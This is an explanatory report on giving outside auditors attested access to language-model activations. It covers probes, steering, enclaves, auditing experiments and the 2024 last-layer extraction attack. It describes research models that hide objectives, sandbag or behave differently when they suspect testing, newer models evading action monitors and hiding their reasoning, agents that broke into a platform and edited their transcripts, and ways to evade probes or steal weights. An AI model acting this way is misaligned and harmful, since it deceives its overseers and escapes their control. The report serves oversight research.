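# Attested outside access to the internal activations of AI models, and why providers grant or refuse it

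## Activations, levels of access and remote attestation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, which means that customers send text over the internet and get text back while the model stays on machines the company controls. For each answer, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which outsiders normally don't see. Outside evaluators, regulators and some customers would like to see them because they can reveal things about a model that its answers don't. The provider, the company that holds the model, worries about its trade secrets. An outsider who receives activations also has no obvious way to tell whether they came from the model that customers use.

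Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, addresses part of that last worry by letting a distant party check which program a machine has loaded. In attested access to activations, an outsider's code computes something from a model's activations, on hardware that issues a signed statement of the software it is running.

### From a token to a vector

Before a model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about four characters long on average. Each token has an identifying number, and the model's first step is to look up that number in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical length of this list as between 768 and 16,384.

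The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from around a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

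h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward)

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. The length of the vector stays the same from the first layer to the last, and only the values change. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and when they speak of reading a language model's activations they usually mean these vectors.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

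Activations are easy to confuse with a model's weights, output probabilities and written reasoning. The weights are the numbers in the lookup table and in all the layers. Training fixes them, they are the same for every user and every question, and anyone with a full copy can run the model. Activations exist only for a particular text, and a new prompt produces new ones. The model computes the output probabilities at the end, from the final vector alone, so they reveal little about how the earlier layers produced that vector. Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is text the model generates before its answer. It consists of tokens like any other output, though it may look like a view of the model's internal workings.

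Activations also take up a lot of space. Avesani and colleagues calculate the size of one layer's activations by multiplying the number of texts, the tokens in each text, the vector length and the bytes per number. With vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, a prompt of a thousand tokens (about 4 kilobytes of text) produces about 8 megabytes of activations per layer, or over 300 megabytes for forty layers. This is a practical reason to compute something small from the activations where the model runs and send out only the result.

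### Probes and steering

The usual small thing to compute is a probe's score. A probe is a little classifier that takes an activation vector as its input. Suppose a model's vectors held three numbers instead of thousands, and that a user's prompt produced this one at some middle layer:

x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5)

Suppose also that someone has trained a probe to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. The probe has three weights of its own, w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), and an offset, b = −0.5. To get the score, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products (mathematicians call this the dot product) and add the offset:

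w·x + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6

If the threshold is 0, the verdict is "flag". A second prompt with the vector (0.5, 1.0, 1.5) scores 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.4 and passes. A linear probe only computes this score and compares it with the threshold, so the verdict depends on the threshold as well as on the activations. At a threshold of 1, the first prompt would pass too. A probe also ignores most of what is in the vector. For example, adding (1, 0, 2) to the first vector leaves the score at 0.6, because the two changes cancel.

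Real probes work the same way with longer lists. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four open models, with vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. The training set had 450 labelled prompts, many of them harmless questions in alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied the unchanged probes to later models that developers had trained from the same four. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before on the same prompt collection. An evaluator may therefore not need to build a new probe for every release, at least within these model families.

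On prompts from a different source, however, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. For some models, the probes' lead over a classifier that had only the words of the prompt also shrank. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The probe's author chooses a label such as "harmful request" or "deception" to describe a score, and that description can be wrong.

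Providers use probes themselves. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. A probe adds little cost because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. Kramár and colleagues also found that existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones. They designed new kinds that handle long prompts better, but report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

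Unlike probing, steering changes the model's computation. In its simplest form, the basic setting of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), it replaces the vector h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. A common choice for v is the average activation over one group of examples minus the average over another. The weights stay fixed, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, but the remaining layers work from the altered vector and produce different probabilities for the next token. In the toy example, setting α = −1 and v = (1, 0, 0) turns x into (1.0, −1.0, 0.5). The probe's score drops to −0.2 and its verdict flips, although the user's prompt is the same.

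Reading activations and changing them are therefore separate permissions, and a provider can grant one without the other. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM, a program for running language models, with separate components for saving the activations of selected layers and modifying them.

### Three levels of access, and one in between

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) defines three levels of access that an outside evaluator may have to a model. Black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. It can also include the raw chain of thought, snapshots from earlier in training, a version without safety training, and the option to switch off the filters around the model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output probabilities and inner activations,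 and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further) on data of their choosing. White-box access is full access, which lets the evaluator view and change activations, obtain gradients (the signals that guide changes to the weights in training), and fine-tune towards any objective.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations still rely on black-box access, even though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny.

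Charnock and colleagues then combine access to the model, information about it and time to study it into bundles. They match each bundle to a standard in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define that word.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal | At least 20 | Best practice |
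| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the software picks tokens, output probabilities and filter responses | Substantial | At least 20 | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Comprehensive | More than 20 | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as a grey-box method, but they leave it out of their list for AL2, the grey-box level, and first include it at AL3, along with gradients and everything else. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, use the same three levels but place reading selected activations at AL2 and reading all of them at AL3. They also list reading and writing as separate types of access. Their arrangement is better for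 present purposes, because a probe on one layer needs far less than white-box access, and nobody should have to ask for the weights to run one. Because the two papers differ, a contract for "AL2 access" is ambiguous about activations unless it mentions them by name.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a further option "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator may run any process on the model, but only indirectly, and may not copy the weights. According to the paper, this permits every other technique that white-box access permits, from fine-tuning to attacks on the activations.

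A provider can give outside evaluators access through a programming interface to which they submit requests. It can also give them a mock model and data on which to write and debug their code, then run that code on the real model and data. Evaluators who need unrestricted access could work on the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors work at the sites they inspect.

Casper and colleagues warn that an evaluator might be able to reconstruct the weights from some results, such as the products of weights and activations, even if the weights themselves never leave the provider. They suggest that providers should be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. De facto white-box access depends on egress control, the rules on what may leave the machine, in what form and how much of it.

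It also requires each side to trust the other. The provider has to run an outside evaluator's code on systems that hold its model weights, and the evaluator has to trust that the provider ran the code unaltered on the model it named.

### How remote attestation works

Attestation starts from an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. Running programs this way is called confidential computing. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that data stay encrypted in memory, and that the processor decrypts them only for the program inside the enclave and encrypts the results on the way out.

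Isolation alone is of little use to someone far away, who cannot see whether a program is running in an enclave or which program it is. Suppose a provider has put its encrypted weights on a rented machine where an evaluator's probe will run. Before the provider hands over the decryption key, the exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. Provider and evaluator agree on the software and compute its hash, a short string that a standard function derives from the code. Changing a single character of the code gives a different hash. Both sides keep the agreed hash as a reference.
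2. The owner of the machine loads the software into an enclave. The hardware computes the hash of what it has actually received.
3. The verifier, here the provider or someone it trusts, sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
4. The hardware puts the hash and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key protected inside the chip. The chip maker has certified that key.
5. The verifier makes three checks. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificate, the hash must match the reference, and the nonce must be the one just sent. Without the nonce, a dishonest host could replay an old report from a day when everything was in order.
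6. If all three checks succeed, the holder of the decryption key sends it over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. If any check fails, the weights stay locked.

Bicakci (2026) lists the three checks in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a design for public agencies that score grant applications with a language model. ANSSI explains that the key has to come last because the software is not encrypted before it starts, so the host could read any secret packed inside it. The evaluator can also run the same checks to make sure that nobody has swapped its probe for another program. In the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, which sets out an architecture for these exchanges on the internet, the attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier is the machine that appraises it, and the relying party is whoever acts on the outcome.

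Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which adds a second chip to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection works only alongside a protected virtual machine on an ordinary processor. Intel describes attesting both chips together as more secure than attesting the GPU alone. For the GPU, NVIDIA runs a service that compares the device's evidence with known-good values and returns a signed pass or fail. Under the draft internet specification *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), the relying party should release its secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others.

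### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report proves that genuine hardware loaded particular code. Bicakci claims no more than this for the grant-scoring design, and says that attestation cannot show that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct. Claims about attested activations should be limited in the same way.

A hash identifies code but does not show that it is safe. If the agreed software has a bug that leaks weights, attestation will confirm that the buggy version is running, so someone has to read the code first. The hash also may not cover everything. ANSSI points out that a host can add unmeasured memory to an enclave after startup, and that cloud companies often insert their own startup software. The remedy is for each piece of code to verify the next before launching it. As of October 2025, ANSSI found no cloud offering of protected virtual machines that let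 a customer audit that whole chain. Hardware makers also exclude physical attacks from their promises, and researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves.

An enclave can hash the weights along with the code, as Bicakci's design does, so that the verifier knows which model file the probe examined. This doesn't show that customers' questions go to the same file, and a provider could in principle submit one model for inspection and sell another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the first thing an outside evaluation has to establish is that the inspected model is the one in use. It suggests running the commercial service in an enclave too and comparing the weights and code on both sides, which demands much more of the provider than a one-off inspection.

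Attestation also doesn't establish what a probe's score means. If Tsatsos's probes ran in an enclave, the signature on their results would be valid, but they would still flag about a third of the harmless prompts that merely sound bad.

### The parties

These arrangements can involve seven parties. The provider holds the weights and decides who may access them. The evaluator brings the tests and often the probe. The cloud host runs the machines. The chip maker certifies the signing keys and publishes the known-good values for its own firmware, so the other parties have to trust it. A thief with a chip's private keys could forge any report. The deployer, such as a grant agency, builds the model into a product or service. The user types the prompts, and because the model computes its activations from them, access to activations can expose the user's private information as well as the provider's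 secrets. The regulator wants evidence that the others have met their obligations.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Governments also act as evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. In Bicakci's design, an agency that runs its own model is both provider and deployer, which simplifies the arrangement.

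An enclave is meant to keep the cloud host away from the data, but ANSSI notes that hosts often manage their customers' encryption keys as well. A host that decides when to release the key can get at the data without attacking the enclave. ANSSI concludes that such a customer has to trust the host anyway, and that the enclave then serves only as a second line of defence. A provider that wants stronger protection has to hold the key itself or give it to someone independent of the host. In either case, a failure at the key holder can bring the whole service down.

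## What access to internals added in auditing experiments

Giving auditors attested access to activations takes enclaves, signed reports and independent key holders. That effort is worthwhile only if auditors can learn things from activations that simpler access would miss, and the experimental results are mixed. In a comparison across 56 models with planted misbehaviour, tools that used activations did worse than the best ways of questioning the model. Other experiments, mostly on models that recognise possible tests, used activations to find things that questioning had missed.

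### The argument in 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits, outside evaluators of leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, only queries and a little documentation to work with. Some companies wanted to keep access this limited. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as checking inputs against outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

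Their main point is that an auditor who finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer has shown that the failure exists, but one who tries ten thousand prompts and finds nothing has shown much less, because the possible prompts are practically endless and the auditor had to guess which ones to try. Backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, tend to escape such tests. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them while leaving the flaw in place. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since language models' explanations often don't match how they arrived at an answer.

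An auditor with access to a model's gradients can compute which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a bad answer, instead of trying changes blindly. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 were first developed as gradient attacks on open models and happened to work on the closed ones too. An auditor can also alter the activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger through text, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. All of these methods require more than read access to activations.

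Casper and colleagues give an example of how reading activations, without changing them, could help an auditor test whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect cases in which the model doesn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had revealed themselves to be conservative or liberal. But this will rarely happen, because a capable model that has just read a statement of someone's politics almost certainly represents it somewhere. The auditor then learns only that pandering is possible. And if one classifier fails to find the information, a better one might succeed.

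Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These help an auditor trace a problem to its source. Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and didn't experimentally compare auditors with different kinds of access. Anthropic came closer to doing so the following year.

### The model with a hidden objective

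In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a flaw into a language model and asked four teams to find it. The flaw involved reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of getting high grades from reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

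The four teams did not know what they were looking for. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, had no training data, and did not find it.

The fourth team lacked both the activations and the training data, so its failure doesn't show that the activations made the difference. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (tools that break an activation vector into components a person can interpret), attacks on the model's behaviour, and searches of the training data. The training data included the invented documents, so a team that searched for the right words could read about the flaw directly. Only one team worked without this access, and other people with the same limited access might have succeeded.

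Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that requires no access to activations. The auditor formats the prompt so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

An evaluator who reads activations through an enclave wouldn't automatically get the training data too, so the 2025 result is little evidence of how well such an evaluator would perform.

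### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools one at a time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and some pass off fake solutions to impossible programming problems as complete.

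The four versions of a behaviour differ in how the models were trained. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, a method inspired by the hidden-objective experiment. Many models then confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues collected the confessions and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They trained half of the models on only the rewritten answers. They also trained the rest to avoid the original confessions, and those models hid the behaviour better.

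The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in each configuration, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool. They couldn't have repeated the test this way with human teams, because a team knows the answer after one game.

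With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked without activations:

- text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format
- user sampling, the technique of having the model write the user's next message
- prefilling, which fixes the first words of the model's answer

On their own, these three did no better than chat. When a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for each of them, which is called scaffolding, the success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. None of the five tools that read or changed activations did as well. One of them, steering the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated those faults.

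How the target had learned its behaviour made a large difference, as these results from Sheshadri and colleagues show:

| Source of the behaviour | Training to hide it | Activation tools, on average, against chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers only | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and confessions | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
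| Conversations | Rewritten answers only | About level | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers and confessions | 3.8 points lower | Little or no gain |

On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Activations did help in some cases. Chat alone exposed one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. But scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling, which don't use activations, each exposed it in 15. With the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, no activation tool helped, while scaffolded user sampling exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

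The auditor was part of the problem. With the models that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder gave it a good clue by picking out components for the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor still asked generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of activation tools too long and noisy for the auditor to use directly, and they expect more capable agents to depend less on having it prepared for them. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a good auditor could probably do more with activations than these numbers suggest.

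However, the choice of targets may have made the activation tools look more effective than they are. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training could be spread across more of them.

The best "black-box" tools required access that ordinary chatbot users don't have. A chat product wraps the user's text in its own format and decides where the model's answer begins. Raw text completion and prefilling remove those restrictions without exposing activations, so a provider should find them easier to grant than access to internals.

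Sheshadri and colleagues also cite two results that favour access to internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A regulator who wants to know what an update changed might use a similar comparison.

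### Turning activations into sentences

A later tool addresses the problem of noisy output, and its makers tried it on the hidden-objective model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer (AV), receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes this error as small as possible on average:

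‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

This is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The distance can be small only if the text carries information about h. After training, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, on a scale where always guessing the average vector scores zero.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The explanations still contain false statements. For example, the explanation for a passage about a royal dynasty might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several neighbouring tokens, because these themes are more likely to be right.

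Auditing agents with this tool were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the hidden-objective model's behaviour. They could also succeed when the data that had taught the model its flaw was used neither in the audit nor in training the tool. Unlike the 2025 experiment, this separates the effect of activations from that of training data, and it shows that activations can be enough without training data. The result covers only one model, though, which had learned about grader errors from invented documents. In AuditBench, activation tools clearly beat chat only on models taught by documents.

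An outside evaluator would also have trouble building such a tool. Both halves start as copies of the target model, so permission to read activations isn't enough. The provider would have to either train the tool itself, which leaves the evaluator relying on the provider's translation, or let the evaluator train copies of the model on the provider's machines.

In practice, the tool has worked best together with training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The explanations of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they traced the behaviour to prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated responses.

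### Suspected tests and missing reasoning

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts the same way when it suspects a test. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that gave reason to doubt this. Anthropic placed the model in 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80 it said it suspected a test.

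The researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They computed some by contrasting a sentence that called a scenario fictional with one that called it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though most settings produced rates between 0% and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

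Anthropic interpreted this result fairly mildly. The previous model had misbehaved in about 11% of cases, and the researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles. An evaluator who could only query the model would still have recorded a rate of zero, but would have had reason to doubt it because the model wrote that it suspected a test. To estimate how often the model would misbehave without that suspicion, Anthropic had to change the activations, so read access wouldn't have been enough.

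Reading the activations of newer models gives a rough idea of how often their suspicion of being tested affects what they do. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating the direction or size of the effect this awareness had on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, and an outside evaluator who could only read activations would have the same difficulty.

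The other source auditors have relied on is models' written reasoning. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a study based partly on 25 expert interviews. It reported that existing oversight methods largely worked, but listed more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests that some of this was happening, which it described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Recent models solve harder problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties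 monitors depend on are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies model internals, also writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to speed up the development of monitors that read activations.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to edit those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry points out that, as far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations during the incident. The investigators also couldn't query the model afterwards.

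Querying the model's activations would have been of limited help. Activations take up too much space to store for every conversation, so an investigator normally has to recompute them by running the old text through the model again. If the transcript has been altered, the recomputed activations will be those for the altered text. Probe scores computed during the original run and stored out of the agents' reach would avoid this problem, but an evaluator has to arrange for them before anything goes wrong.

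### How far to trust the tools

White-box methods don't become more reliable when black-box methods get weaker. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. AISI likewise finds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post Smith wrote with seven colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, describes a move away from complete explanations of neural networks towards practical problems. As Henry notes, they concede that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps, which is where the worrying incidents have occurred.

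A provider could also evade a probe deliberately. Bailey and colleagues, whose work Henry cites, drove a probe's detection rate to zero, but they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. A provider always controls the training. If an evaluator hands over its probe for inspection, the provider could train the next model to pass it, perhaps unintentionally, by using the same probe to measure progress. An evaluator would benefit from keeping some probes private, but the provider has good reason to read any code that runs next to its weights.

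### Which questions need activations

For checking whether a model has a bad habit, the evidence favours first asking for better ways to question it: raw text completion, prefilling and enough queries to use them properly. Fine-tuning more directly tests what a model can do when it is trying, or when someone retrains it. Tracing where a flaw came from is mainly a matter of examining the training data, although activations may suggest where to look.

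The case for access to activations is strongest when auditors can't rely on the model's text. An auditor may need to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't say so, or what it was responding to when it acted without writing any reasoning. Reading activations gives evidence on both questions, though the evidence will contain errors. To find out how the model would have behaved without the suspicion, the auditor also needs to steer the activations, or else use a test realistic enough not to raise suspicion. Neither questioning a large model nor reading its activations is yet adequate to show that it lacks a given failure altogether, which is the assurance Casper and colleagues most wanted.

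## The 2024 extraction of a production model's last layer, and what activations could leak

Providers of closed models fear that an outsider who collects enough numbers from a model could rebuild it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for one layer. They recovered the final weight matrix of two OpenAI models for under $20, using the interface that any paying customer had. They saw no activations, so someone who does see them could learn at least as much.

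### Finding the width from the scores

A language model's scores for the tokens in its vocabulary, called logits, come from multiplying its final vector by a matrix:

z = W·g(p)

Here g(p) is the final vector for the prompt p, and its number of entries, h, is the model's width. The matrix W has one row for each token and h columns, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is a combination of W's h columns, so the 32,000 scores can vary in at most h independent directions.

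A toy model with a width of two and four tokens makes this visible. Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. Three prompts produce the final vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). An outsider sees only the scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would add another combination of the first two columns. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns that can be combined to give all the others. Here the rank is 2, so the outsider knows the hidden width is 2.

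In a real model, rounding errors keep any column from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a singular value decomposition, which writes the table of scores as a product of three matrices, Q = UΣVᵀ. The numbers in Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly the columns extend along perpendicular directions. For the toy table they are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0. With rounding errors the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values.

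On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after value 2,047. For five of the six open models tested, the method's estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues traced this difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Recovering the matrix

The same decomposition also gives the matrix W, but multiplied by an unknown matrix G with h rows and h columns (UΣ = W·G). In the toy example, the outsider can take the first two columns of the table as a guess at W. Multiplying the guess by (1, 0) gives the scores for prompt 1, and so does multiplying the true W by (1, 2). A model built on the guess, with its internal vectors changed to match, would give the same scores for every prompt. An outsider who sees only the scores therefore can't tell the two models apart, and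 Carlini and colleagues prove that exact recovery from scores is impossible for transformers, the usual design of language models.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains how to narrow this ambiguity. Modern models rescale the final vector to a fixed length, so all such vectors lie on a sphere. The matrix W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid to the scores determines W up to a rotation.

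### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. Subtracting the known bias gave each token's score relative to that first choice. They worked through the vocabulary this way, then repeated the process until the number of prompts exceeded the model's width.

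| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission beforehand and confirmed all five widths. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage matched the real ones almost exactly after the researchers corrected for G.

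The team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the history. The researchers found the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the affected companies that December. After the usual 90 days, Google restricted queries that combined a bias with log probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never let users set a bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

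The restriction made the attack about ten times as expensive but did not prevent it. A user who can set a bias but sees no probabilities can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per score. Hiding the numbers is therefore not enough if the user can adjust what affects the output and see how it changes.

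*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) instead proposes perturbing the scores to hide the width. Plain random noise hides it poorly, judging by Khilar's tests on a toy model with a width of 64. Even when the noise was about as large as the scores, the attack found the right width, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

### What activations would add

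Someone with raw activations can find the model's width by counting the numbers in one vector. If the provider offers activations from every layer, they can also find the depth. An evaluator who writes a linear probe generally needs to know the width, because the probe has one weight for each number in the vector. Width often indicates roughly how large a model is, and OpenAI's request shows that a provider may regard it as confidential.

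Activations also remove the ambiguity in the last matrix. Suppose the outsider in the toy example learns that the final vectors for the first two prompts were (1, 2) and (3, 1). Token A scored 1 and 3, so its row (a, b) must satisfy a + 2b = 1 and 3a + b = 3. The only solution is (1, 0), which is the true row. For a real model, an outsider with the full scores and the exact vectors that enter the matrix could solve for all of it. As many prompts as the model's width would be enough if their vectors were linearly independent.

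Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers below, which are not simple matrix multiplications. Khilar argues that outputs lack the information needed to recover those layers. In one small network, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix without affecting any output.

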